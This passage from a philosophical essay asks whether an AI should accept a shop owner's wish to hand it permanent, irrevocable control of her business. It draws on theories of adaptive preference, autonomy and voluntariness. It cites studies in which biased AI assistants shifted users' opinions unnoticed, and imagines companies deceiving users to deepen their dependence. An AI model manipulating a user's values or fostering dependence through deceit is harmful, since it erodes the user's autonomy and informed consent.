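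But it is hard to know what an informed Dana would choose, and Baber faces some of the problems here that Nussbaum finds in Harsanyi. Baber counts unfamiliarity with other moral codes as a kind of missing information, so she would need to explain which lessons inform people and which indoctrinate them, as with the two kinds of video. Some women's preferences also don't seem to improve along with their options. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination after receiving small loans that were supposed to free them from it, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains this preference satisfactorily.

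### Whose list is it?

An AI that used Nussbaum's list would be telling Dana that control over her life is important, even if she says it isn't important to her. Philosophers call a view perfectionist if it holds that some things are good for people whether or not people value them. Nussbaum came to reject that label, and presents the list as a political agreement that people with very different ideas of a good life can share. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences is still perfectionist.

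Terlazzo distinguishes letting people live by their own convictions from treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum does the first, because she would secure people's opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. But a state that declares certain capabilities essential to a human life tells citizens who disagree that they are mistaken about their own lives, and Terlazzo thinks it owes them more respect. Dana can ignore an AI's opinion more easily than a government's. Still, it would be odd for an AI to accept her authority over what she eats and wears but deny it over how much authority she wants. This does not settle whether refusing her on that ground would be hard paternalism.

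Terlazzo also finds a problem with the idea of internal capability. Someone brought up to think only of her own interests may be unable to care for others, because she sees no value in it. So having a capability may sometimes require valuing it. If practical reason works this way and Dana sees no value in making her own decisions, she lacks the capability to make them, and she could prove otherwise only by coming to value making them. Yet someone who had never lost any skill could want the same arrangement and be treated as an authority on her own good. Nussbaum doesn't draw this conclusion. Terlazzo reconstructs it from what Nussbaum says about habit and deprivation, but it is a good warning that anyone who assesses Dana's wish must leave her some way to show that the wish is sound without giving it up.

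The philosopher Serene Khader is less worried about perfectionism. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing, and we believe they might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

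Dana's wish may well meet the last of these conditions, since three months back in charge might change her mind. The wish is less clearly inconsistent with basic flourishing, because she would still have food, friends and a good income, though little say in her own life. The condition about how she formed the wish is the hardest to meet. She has had money, help and free time for two years, and getting out of practice hardly makes that deprivation. So her wish is probably not adaptive in Khader's sense. The same request might be adaptive if it came from a woman who had leaned on the AI because she was ill and too poor to pay a bookkeeper.

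Terlazzo's own proposal, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), sets requirements for the options a person has but not for the one she ends up preferring. Bad options can therefore leave someone with too little autonomy, but the proposal rules out no idea of a good life in advance. Dana's wish to surrender control could be fully her own if she formed it while she had good alternatives, such as an arrangement she could cancel, or a few months with enough income and help to relearn the business. An alternative that she is now too out of practice to manage would hardly count as a good one.

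This account seems to me the fairest to Dana, because she can satisfy it without agreeing with anyone about the value of control. It gives the AI a reason to make sure her alternatives are real before giving any weight to her rejection of them. It also raises a problem for the arrangement, which would remove all those alternatives on the day it began. Even if Dana's choice to enter it were autonomous, her staying in it would not be a choice among good options.

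## Whether endorsement on reflection can clear the wish

Nussbaum and Terlazzo disagree about whether an outsider may tell Dana how much control should matter to her. An AI could avoid that dispute by letting Dana decide after she has thought it over, and Anthropic has given Claude a rule of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell the model not to foster reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and describe acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic uses the document to train Claude and does not appear to have replaced it since January 2026.

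Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Most people would approve of that reliance if asked, just as most are content not to know how to mend a boiler. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

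Dana is a harder case. She hasn't said that she wants to get better at bargaining, and she would say that she has already reflected. The rule also concerns reliance, and she is asking for much more than that. The word "would" leaves open when she reflects, what she knows at the time and which of her values she uses. These details could change the answer for Dana, but they matter little when someone asks for a piece of code, because that person would probably approve in any case.

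### Approving of one's own desires

The idea that people make a desire their own by approving of it owes much to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want to do things, and they also want some of their desires to win out over others. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants a different desire to move him, so he can say he takes it against his will. The other is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his will isn't free, because the craving would win whether he approved of it or not.

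The South Korean teacher who complained that her reliance on AI was turning into a loss of initiative is a little like the unwilling addict. Dana is more like the willing one, since she wants the AI to take over and is glad that she wants it. If she can no longer run the shop alone, she would have to go on relying on the AI even if she hated it. On Frankfurt's account, her reliance is still her own because she endorses it.

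But something else may have produced her approval. Gerald Dworkin tried to deal with this by adding a second condition. As Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy*, the person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and that identification must not result from influences that make it alien to her. If a hypnotist made Dana both want to give up her shop and approve of wanting it, she would meet the first condition but fail the second. Vice argues that some people meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

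John Christman made the history of the desire part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman (1991) proposed in *Autonomy and Personal History*. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
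- her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In a later chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers a person's attitude to a trait in light of how she acquired it. She lacks autonomy with respect to the trait if learning its history would make her disavow it and feel deeply alienated from it. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would reject the cause once she learned this, her devotion isn't autonomous. But someone who thinks her parents were too strict can still accept the way she turned out. A person can also have some regret about a trait and still be autonomous, because alienation in Christman's sense means wanting to be rid of the trait and feeling constrained by it as if from outside.

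The two versions can give different answers about Dana because the 1991 test depends on the values she had while the wish was forming, and the later test depends on the values she has now. If she could have watched her bargaining get worse month by month two years ago, while her wish to give it up grew stronger, she might well have resisted, perhaps by keeping one supplier for herself. In that case she fails the 1991 test. But if someone explains the same history to her today, she may say that it has turned out fine, and then she passes the later test.

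Colburn's test for covert influence also involves telling Dana where her wish came from, but it checks whether the cause would keep working once she knew about it, while Christman's test depends on how she would feel about the wish. After learning the cause, she might still want to hand over the shop but feel that wish as a craving she would like to lose. In that case, the influence need not have been covert, but she would still lack autonomy with respect to the wish.

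### When reliance has shaped the judge

Dana has to do this reflecting herself, and relying on AI may have changed both her judgement and her values. If it has made her care less about running her own affairs, she will see little to object to when she learns how that happened. This makes the test easier to pass the more her reliance has changed her.

Christman noticed this problem in a similar proposal by the philosopher Robert Young. If conditioning is strong enough, it can control what a person identifies with even after she learns about it. Christman therefore requires that nothing prevent normal self-awareness while she reflects. His examples are drugs that stop her concentrating, torture or intimidation, and an education that gave her hardly any chance to question things. He describes these severe influences as factors that guarantee a particular result. Two years of help with budgets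 does not guarantee one, as the young adults who regretted depending on chatbots show. Dana probably meets the requirement, but someone under a mild, steady influence could meet it too.

Buijsman and colleagues give two reasons to expect such an influence. One is that AI systems seldom show when they are failing. MRI operators can see when a patient hasn't held her breath and pause the scan, and pilots train to respond to warning lights. But people who use AI often know only how reliable it is in general, which makes it hard to tell when they should stop and question it. Suppose the AI wrote a letter that hurt one of Dana's staff, who never mentioned it. Dana will count that letter as a success, so when she looks back on two good years and approves of them, she is judging a record that leaves out some of the mistakes.

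The other reason is that AI can shift people's opinions and values without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people tended to write posts that matched the assistant's bias and to give similar opinions when the researchers asked them afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and only 30% when it didn't. In another experiment (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI made more mistakes than people without it, and still did after the researchers took the AI away.

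Buijsman and colleagues suggest that small shifts like these could build up over long use until a person has values she never had a chance to accept or reject. They think this would be harder to reverse than the loss of a skill. Taking away the AI may be enough to bring back the skill, but someone whose values have changed has a reason, by her new values, to keep them.

The experiments support this only weakly. They were short, they used bias that the researchers had built in, and neither tested whether people came to care less about being in control. Buijsman and colleagues present the build-up over time as a hypothesis. It could happen to Dana if the AI's drafts have always described the slow assistant as a problem to solve. She may have begun to see him that way herself, and could have changed her mind about what she owes him without forming any new opinion about AI.

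Buijsman and colleagues want people at least to be able to notice that their values have shifted. Dana could compare the letters she wrote to her staff three years ago with the ones she signs now. She may find the old letters kinder and want to write that way again. If she finds them soft, she will be glad she has changed, but she will be judging by her present values. Noticing the shift gives her a choice she didn't have before, but she can't make it from a neutral position.

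Nobody else reflects from a neutral position either, since everyone's values came from parents, friends and work. Christman reviews evidence that people are often wrong about themselves even without AI. They tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, and they more readily accept claims that fit their picture of themselves. Reflection can also lead people away from what they really want. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is married to someone else but in love with his cousin Sue, and on reflection he decides that he feels only friendly concern for her. Dana might likewise conclude on reflection that a proper shop owner does her own books, even though her relief at not doing them is a better sign of what she wants.

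So the circularity alone doesn't justify dismissing Dana's approval, or we would have to dismiss everyone's. It is a stronger objection when there is a specific reason to think that reliance has affected the judgement in question, such as the missing record of mistakes.

### Whose approval counts

One way to break the circle would be to rely on Dana's judgement from two years ago, before the AI did any of her work, when she had her skills and reliance had not yet influenced her values. If she would have been horrified then by the arrangement she now wants, that seems worth knowing, and the 1991 version of Christman's test gives it a lot of weight. But she also knew much less. She had never had her evenings free, and the AI systems she knew about were far less capable than today's. People often end up happily doing things that would have horrified them when they were younger. If we think it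 is wrong for Dana to bind her future self, we should also hesitate to give her past self a veto, because that would bind the present Dana to opinions she has given up.

The present Dana is the one making the request, it is her shop, and she will be overruled if the AI refuses. Christman gives a reason to respect her approval even if she doesn't know herself well. He distinguishes two kinds of authority to speak for oneself. A person may have it because she knows best what she values, or because it is her place to decide what she is committed to. Evidence that people misunderstand their own motives mostly threatens the first kind. Christman is writing about citizens who have to justify political principles to one another, but the distinction fits Dana fairly well. She may be wrong about why she wants her evenings and still be the right person to say how much they matter.

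This kind of authority doesn't extend to facts. Dana's commitments don't determine whether she can still read a set of accounts or how the AI has treated her suppliers. Most of the consequences of an irreversible arrangement will also fall on Dana in ten or twenty years, and the present Dana speaks for her older self only by default.

A third candidate is Dana after six months of running the shop herself, a longer version of the trial that Elster's test requires. She would probably be the best informed of the three, because she would have her skills back and could spot mistakes she misses now.

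But practice can change what Dana wants just as reliance can, and it would be arbitrary to call one effect reflection and the other distortion. Someone could also choose the length of practice to get the answer they want. If Dana still wanted to surrender control after six months, they could prescribe six more. And unless she agrees to the practice, the AI would be refusing a customer's actual request because of its guess about what she would say if she had practiced.

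Which Dana has authority matters less when all three would agree. All three would probably approve of leaving the monthly takings to the AI, and perhaps the flour too. They are most likely to disagree about giving up the power to cancel. If Dana keeps that power, nobody has to choose among the three, because the present Dana can hand over the work today and a later Dana can decide whether to continue. An irreversible arrangement leaves the whole decision to the present Dana.

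### An AI that meets Dana late

So far we have assumed that if Dana's wish was a bad one to form, getting what she wants is also bad for her. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that this doesn't follow. Her argument depends on transformative experiences, which change both what people know and what they want, as falling in love can (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Terlazzo thinks such an experience can leave someone with an adaptive preference that is now good for her to satisfy, because she has become a person whom it suits. It may still be true that, before the change, she would have been better off with a different experience that led her to want something else. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

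Suppose that two years ago Dana could have become someone who loves running her shop or someone who loves having it run for her. Becoming the first might have been better for her. But if she has thoroughly become the second, making her spend her evenings on the accounts would give her a life that doesn't suit her.

This matters for an AI that meets Dana only now, perhaps because she changed provider last month. According to the abstract in Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019), on standard accounts adaptive preferences are always bad for people, so talking people out of them always helps. If Terlazzo is right, the new AI can't assume that talking Dana out of her wish would help her. It can't change how the wish began, and trying to undo the wish might make her worse off. It has good reason to do her books without making her relearn how first, even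 if she would have been better off if she had never stopped doing them herself.

The argument gives much less support to the irreversible part of her request. It applies to preferences that have already changed the person, and two years may not have changed Dana that deeply. More importantly, she was already used to leaving the bookkeeping to an AI when the new one arrived, but she has never lived without the power to overrule the AI. For that change, she is still at the earlier stage, where Terlazzo allows that a different path might be better for her.

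The case is harder to defend for the AI that has worked for Dana all along. If it is good to satisfy entrenched wishes, a company could create a need and then truthfully say that its customers are better off having it met, but that wouldn't justify how it created the need. Askell and colleagues' rule partly covers this. Under it, Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and this applies while the reliance is still growing. Someone who began using an AI for her budgets last week is at that stage now, and her approval in two years won't show that the AI served her well this year.

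### Approval without control

All these accounts make Dana's autonomy depend on her attitude to her own desires. The philosopher Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out the most important thing. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she describes a man who chose slavery, is content with it and would choose it again. Frankfurt's account, and perhaps Christman's, would count him as autonomous if his reflection was sound. Oshana says he isn't, because other people have the power to decide how he lives. In later work she describes a doctor who gives up her profession for a life of obedience under the Taliban and sincerely believes in it. Oshana accepts that the woman chose this life but denies that she is autonomous while living it.

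On Oshana's view, Dana would lose her autonomy on the day the arrangement began, no matter how much she approved of it or how well the AI behaved. The view also avoids the circularity, because we can see who controls the shop without judging the quality of Dana's reflection.

Its obvious weakness is that it seems to ignore what people want. Christman (1991) objects to any account of autonomy that leaves out the person's own attitude. For any process that is supposed to destroy autonomy, he says, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. It would be odd to say that she isn't governing herself when she is choosing in exactly the way she wanted. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience might be offended to hear that her life isn't her own, and the same could be true of Dana.

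Oshana can accept much of this. A person can autonomously choose a life without autonomy, and she may value other things in that life more. But then Oshana's view mainly describes what Dana would be giving up. It doesn't discredit the wish, because Dana can still overrule the AI when she makes her request, so she may well be autonomous by Oshana's standard.

Baumann (2008) suggests judging a theory of autonomy by whether it describes a valuable condition and whether it serves the purposes for which morality, politics and law need the idea. Oshana's theory does well on the first test, since being able to direct one's own life is valuable and a contented slave can't do it. It is less helpful here on the second, because we also use autonomy to decide whose word to accept. If we stopped accepting people's word whenever they lacked control over their lives, those with the least control would also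 lose their say about what should happen to them. Christman's account is better suited to deciding whether Dana may speak for herself, and Oshana's to describing what autonomy she would have left after handing over control.

### How far her approval goes

We would learn more from Dana's disapproval than from her approval. If she learned how her wish had developed and recoiled from it, she would do so despite two years that had probably made her more comfortable relying on the AI. If she approves, the AI has to consider how much of her approval comes from those same two years. Her approval would count for more if she had talked to someone other than the AI, knew about its mistakes and still felt the same after a bad week. A *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Politics of Persons*, a later book by Christman, describes alienation as a mixture of judgement and feeling that shows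 up across a variety of situations, so a single calm conversation would be weak evidence that Dana is not alienated from her wish.

According to the same review, hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement for autonomy. Dana's case also raises a practical problem, because an AI that only predicts what she would approve of must rely on a picture of her that it formed while she was relying on it. The prediction is good enough for a few lines of code. But before taking over someone's business, the AI should tell that person what it knows about how the wish arose and let them reflect on it themselves.

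If Dana does this and still wants to delegate, her approval is a good reason to accept that the wish is hers, even if reliance helped to produce it. It doesn't show that she has kept the skill to judge the AI's work or that she will feel the same in ten years. Christman also requires that an autonomous person be able to change the traits she feels alienated from. His example is an addict who sees clearly what is wrong with his life but can't resist the drug. If Dana came to regret her arrangement, she could understand exactly how she got into it and still be unable to change it, because the AI would be following her earlier instruction to ignore her.

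## When a choice shaped by reliance is voluntary

People often act voluntarily on wishes that have a dubious history. A man may have trained as an accountant only because his father insisted. If a firm offers him a post twenty years later, he can still accept it voluntarily, since he knows what the work is like and could turn it down. Dana might likewise be acting voluntarily on her wish to hand everything over, even if that wish is adaptive by Elster's test or Nussbaum's.

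### Voluntary enough

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, describes a perfectly voluntary choice. The person making it is competent, and nobody is coercing her or manipulating her by subtler means such as hypnosis. She isn't mistaken about her circumstances or about where each option is likely to lead. She also isn't exhausted, enraged, drunk, in pain or short of time. Hardly any choice meets all these conditions, and Feinberg doesn't think it should have to. Someone with a headache can still choose voluntarily to take an aspirin, and someone who loses a bet can have placed it voluntarily even though she was wrong about the outcome.

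Feinberg asks instead whether a choice is voluntary enough, which depends on what is at stake. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it's strawberry, someone at the table might tell him but shouldn't stop him. If he is about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs, they should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. A choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or more likely. It must also be more voluntary when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can undo it if they misjudged whether the person meant it. If the man knows it's arsenic and has fully chosen to eat it, Feinberg would let him go ahead, as the soft paternalist would at Mill's bridge. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that some of the interference Feinberg counts as soft paternalism is actually hard paternalism.

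By this standard, Dana's choice can be barely voluntary if she is letting the AI handle a few calls to the flour merchant, but it must be highly voluntary if she is handing over every decision permanently. The standard is higher in the second case because she could lose more. Feinberg warns against raising it because someone thinks a person's goal isn't worth the risk, since that would replace her judgement of what matters with theirs.

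Feinberg does think it matters whether Dana knows of a safer way to reach the same goal. If she wants her evenings free and hasn't realised that an arrangement she could cancel would free them just as well, her choice is less voluntary than it looks. Once someone has told her, she may still prefer an arrangement she can't cancel, perhaps because the finality appeals to her. Feinberg would then let her proceed, even if she couldn't explain the appeal, unless the preference was so bizarre that it raised real doubts about her sanity.

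### Ignorance, impairment or neither

Nobody has threatened Dana, and she is competent by any ordinary measure. If her choice isn't fully voluntary, the most likely reason is that she doesn't know how much skill she has lost. Feinberg borrows a distinction from Aristotle between choosing in ignorance and choosing because of it. If Dana would still hand over the shop after learning that she would need six months to get back into practice, her ignorance makes no difference to her choice. But she may be agreeing only because she assumes that she could step in at once if the AI company went bankrupt. In that case she is choosing because of her ignorance, and her choice isn't voluntary enough for something she can't undo.

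Hearing the facts may not be enough to make a choice voluntary. Feinberg imagines a man who wants to start taking heroin. He may not know that it is addictive, or he may know but expect to settle at a steady dose, as people do with coffee. Or he may know all the risks without taking them to heart, and Feinberg suggests that talking to advanced addicts might help with that. If the man still wants heroin once he fully appreciates the danger, his choice is voluntary even by the high standard that applies to it. Dana could gain a similar appreciation of the risks of handing over control by letting the AI make every decision for a month and ignore her objections, while a friend kept the power to end the trial.

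Dana may also act on her own judgment about things nobody knows. Feinberg compares two men who want to jump off a roof wearing home-made wings. One has wings made of iron, and bystanders may stop him because he is plainly mistaken. The other is a scientist who has spent ten years developing wings from a new plastic. Most of his colleagues doubt his results, but no one can be sure that he is wrong, so Feinberg thinks he has a right to try the wings. Similarly, no one can be sure whether an AI will run a shop well in 2040, but Dana could find out this week whether she can still read a set of accounts.

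Taylor goes further in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy in making a decision. Even if that is right, there would still be good reason to inform Dana. The man with the arsenic directs his own actions, but he isn't choosing to poison himself, and he would want someone to tell him about the arsenic.

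Impaired judgement is a less convincing reason to doubt that Dana's choice is voluntary. The distortions on Feinberg's list, such as fatigue and drink, wear off, whereas Dana has relied on the AI for two years. Failing to spot a supplier's bluff is a gap in her skills, and people with such gaps make voluntary choices every day. Feinberg requires anyone who suspects deeper damage to have evidence of it apart from the choice itself. It would be circular to argue that Dana must be damaged because she chose to give up control of her life, and then to dismiss the choice because she is damaged.

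Feinberg allows us to presume that some choices are not voluntary, because people so rarely make them voluntarily. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand, for example, may stop him first and ask questions afterwards. But Feinberg thinks people's reasons for suicide vary too much to justify such a presumption, and we have almost no experience of people surrendering control to an AI. The reason to check Dana's choice carefully is therefore that it is irreversible. On Feinberg's view, whoever checks it should look into the facts without making her prove that she is sane.

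If Dana came to regret her choice in ten years, that wouldn't show it was involuntary either. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, even though they know that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's account, their choice can still be voluntary enough, because the decision belongs to the present self. Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism, but he agrees that Feinberg's account implies this.

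If Dana is competent, informed and under no pressure, her choice may therefore be voluntary no matter how her wish arose. For Feinberg, a choice is voluntary in most contexts if it faithfully expresses the person's settled values, and he accepts that many of these values come from temperament, loyalties and tastes that people never chose. On this view, people who would fail Elster's test for harmless reasons can still choose voluntarily. But if two years of reliance have changed Dana's values, a choice that expresses her new values is also voluntary, unless someone manipulated her into them.

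Many people without philosophical training seem to judge such cases similarly. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey subtitled "An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives", asked people about a woman who puts up with domestic violence. They often thought that she had adapted to her situation, and tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Their answers did not change with the cultural setting of the story, but they did vary with the respondents' own gender and politics. Some respondents also tended to blame her for what was happening. This is a reason for care, because people who readily call a choice free may also be ready to leave the person who made it without help. The survey shows how people use these words, and they could be wrong about the woman. Nobody has asked them about anyone like Dana, who is in no danger from the AI and could stop using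 it tomorrow.

### No acceptable alternative

Even a well-informed person may have no reasonable alternative. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. She was replying to an article of the same title by Colburn (2008), which retells her example of two women. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays only because she would die trying to cross the desert, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence she can't get through, so she isn't free to leave. But she stays voluntarily, because she is happy there and the fence isn't her reason for staying.

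If Dana can't picture coping alone, she resembles Daisy. If she relies on the AI because she would otherwise lose her livelihood, her reliance isn't voluntary, even if she agreed to it calmly. She may also be wrong about what she can do. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber without knowing that the robber's gun is empty. She could have refused, but she opened the safe because she thought she couldn't, so she acted non-voluntarily. Olsaretti's definition, which Bornschein quotes, also refers to the alternatives that the chooser "believes she faces". So if Dana placed one flour order herself and it went well, her next choice could be voluntary even though her options hadn't changed.

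Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would do more harm than anyone could reasonably expect a person to bear, not merely because another option is far better. He counts harm to the person herself and to anyone whose welfare she treats as her own. More expensive flour and busy evenings don't meet that standard, but bankruptcy might. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options can matter too. Dana might be able to bear losing the shop but not putting six people out of work, and on Olsaretti's view that could be enough to make her reliance non-voluntary.

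This Dana can't do without the AI's help, though she could keep that help and still have the final say. Her lack of alternatives therefore explains why she relies on the AI but not why she would give up the final say. It would explain both if she believed that the company would otherwise withdraw the AI, or that her own interference would ruin the shop. The AI could correct the first belief in a sentence, but checking the second would mean comparing the decisions she has changed with the ones she has left alone.

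Whether Dana's choice seems voluntary also depends on what we compare it with. Feinberg describes a prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence who can go free after one more year if he spends it as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with a free man's consent, his is hardly voluntary, because he is desperate to get out. But if we take the prison as given, and nobody has drugged, threatened or misled him, he can agree voluntarily. Similarly, we can compare Dana with a shop owner who has kept in practice, or we can take her as she is now. Taking her as she is makes sense when she wants help with this week's accounts, but less sense for an arrangement that will last the rest of her life, because she could be back in practice within months.

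A choice can be non-voluntary in Olsaretti's sense without giving anyone a reason to block it. Forcing Daisy out into the desert, for example, wouldn't help her. LSU Law makes a similar point about medicine. The more a patient needs a treatment to stay alive, the less his informed consent means, though he may still have a real choice if more than one treatment would work. Doctors still treat patients in this position. Olsaretti mainly asks when we can hold people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices. If Dana had no acceptable alternative to relying on the AI, the company couldn't fairly tell her later that the consequences were her own doing, but it should keep helping her in the meantime.

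### When injustice has shaped the wish

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives the history of a preference more weight than Feinberg does. He distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which is having the last word, from autonomy as non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. He argues that if an injustice against someone has shaped her preference, acting on it doesn't express her own commitments, even if she wholeheartedly approves of the preference. Her consent then loses some of its force. The fox's change of heart is no problem on this view, because the vine was simply too high, but it would be a problem if someone had stolen his grapes and he had then stopped wanting them.

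An AI doesn't wrong Dana by being so useful that she stops doing her own negotiating. The case would be different if the company had the AI tell her she had done badly whenever she bargained well for herself. Enoch discusses a music lover who prefers philosophy because someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician. If she then lets you take her instruments, he says, her consent may not have its full force. It doesn't matter whether you were the liar. If Dana took her request to a rival company after such deception, her consent would be just as weakened, though the rival's AI might have no way to detect this.

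Many products designed to deepen dependence would fall between these cases. The AI might tell no lies, but never suggest that Dana handle a call herself, and make it tedious to take a task back. To decide whether that is unjust, we need a view of what companies owe their customers. Enoch accepts that his account depends on a theory of justice. He also points out that the argument would be circular if the injustice consisted merely in making the later preference less autonomous. There has to be a separate wrong, such as deceit or an earlier violation of Dana's autonomy. Wanting to keep her as a customer wouldn't count, but it plausibly would be a wrong if the company had promised to keep her in practice, then quietly dropped the feature that did so because customers who stayed in practice cancelled more often.

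To make a preference unsound, the wrong must also have shaped it in the right way. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano. If he comes to love playing, the kidnapping doesn't make that love any less his own. By the same reasoning, if a dishonest company freed Dana's evenings and she came to love gardening in them, her wish to garden would be sound. But her belief that she is hopeless with suppliers would be unsound if it came from the company's lies.

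We might hesitate to accept some consent even when no one in particular has done wrong. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything around him, from school lessons to films, has taught him that only productive lives are worth living. If everyone Dana knows thinks that running one's own affairs is a waste of time, her wish could have a similar source. On Enoch's account, this pressure would weaken her consent only if it violated her rights, and a fashion among shopkeepers seems very unlikely to do that.

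Enoch thinks an injustice takes away less autonomy when it was slight or played only a small part in forming the preference. A person can also make a preference shaped by injustice her own, perhaps by learning how it arose and still endorsing it. An unjust history is not in itself a reason to interfere with a preference. It only weakens one of the usual reasons against interfering, and the person's sovereignty is still at stake. The company that wronged Dana therefore has less right to rely on her consent, but nobody else gains the right to make her decisions for her.

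### Whether voluntary steps add up

Dana chose each handover, so an honest company might argue that she also chose what they led to. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but we still blame him for a crash if he started drinking knowing that he would have to drive home. His responsibility traces back to the moment when he was sober and could have chosen not to drink.

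Dana couldn't have foreseen nearly as much. When she began, about two years ago, neither the Polish colonoscopy study nor most of the experiments on AI and skill had come out. She could have guessed that her bargaining would get rusty, as a foreign language does. She would have found it much harder to predict that she would come to want the AI to run her home, or to want to give up the right to change her mind. She was more like the heroin user who expects to level off than like the driver. A shop owner who starts today has more warning, so tracing will apply to her somewhat better.

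Foresight alone wouldn't make the company's argument work, because tracing can show that someone is to blame but not what they have agreed to. We may blame the drunk man for getting drunk and still take away his car keys. If he sells his house to a stranger for a tenth of its value, the stranger can't keep it just because the man chose to drink. Colburn similarly says that we may criticise people for not correcting a false belief earlier, when they could have, but that this doesn't make what they now do because of that belief any more voluntary.

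Feinberg's sliding standard is another reason why small voluntary steps don't add up to a large voluntary choice. Each time Dana handed over a few calls, little was at stake and she could take them back, so a casual decision was voluntary enough. A hundred casual decisions don't amount to the careful, informed one that permanent surrender requires. The options she was choosing between also matter. Enoch notes that people often consent to one thing rather than a particular alternative. Dana chose to let the AI phone the merchant rather than phone him herself. Nobody asked whether she would rather let the AI make every call or make one a week herself to stay in practice.

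Tracing does support a more modest conclusion. If the company dealt honestly with Dana, she can't expect it to pay for the expensive flour she buys while she relearns how to bargain. She took an ordinary risk and got two years of free evenings in return. If she made the surrender, the company would rely on tracing far more heavily, because her earlier agreement never to ask for her shop back would be its only reason for refusing to return it.

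### Mill on slavery contracts

Mill would not have let the company use that answer. He had two reasons for refusing to enforce a contract of slavery. The first, discussed above, is that the slave's staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. The second is that we let people dispose of their own lives for the sake of their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it. Mill says the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". Both reasons apply to an irreversible surrender, though the second applies less fully to Dana than to a slave.

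Feinberg thinks Mill's second reason would justify too much interference. If we may override people's choices to preserve their future freedom, we could also forbid cigarettes and fried food, since people who die early have no freedom left. He argues that a right to govern oneself includes a right to give it up. If Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and other countries used threats to stop it, they would be violating Canada's sovereignty, even though they were preserving its independence. Mill was not consistent about this. He condemned polygamy among the Mormons of his day, saying it put half the community in chains, but he opposed suppressing it because the women had entered their marriages voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill should have asked how the women came to be willing.

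Feinberg still thinks that courts may refuse to enforce slavery contracts, for reasons that don't depend on overruling anyone's voluntary choice. Such a contract would require very thorough checks that the choice was voluntary, and those checks could fail. It may be better to turn away a hundred people who choose slavery voluntarily than to enslave one who doesn't. Enforcement would also be ugly, with police hunting runaways and courts punishing anyone who helped them. And refusing to enforce the contract wouldn't stop anyone from living as a slave, since a person can obey someone for as long as he likes. If he wants that life for its own sake, the contract would matter only if he changed his mind.

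This last point applies closely to Dana, who can have the AI decide everything tomorrow, and every day after that, without giving up the power to cancel. The clause that removes this power would have no effect until she wanted to cancel. Feinberg also imagines a master who pays ten million dollars in advance and would lose the money if his slave ran away, but the AI company has paid Dana nothing and so has no investment to protect. The checks on her consent would also be a problem, because the AI would be judging whether it was good enough while the AI's maker stood to gain a customer for life.

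Protection against her own second thoughts would be one good reason for Dana to want the clause. Feinberg fully accepts choices of this kind. An alcoholic may take a drug that will make him violently ill if he drinks during the next two weeks, and giving up that one option gives him back many others. But the drug wears off, and he can then decide whether to take it again. Dana could likewise lock herself out of the business for a month at a time, which would stop her from meddling without binding her for life.

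### The three versions of Dana

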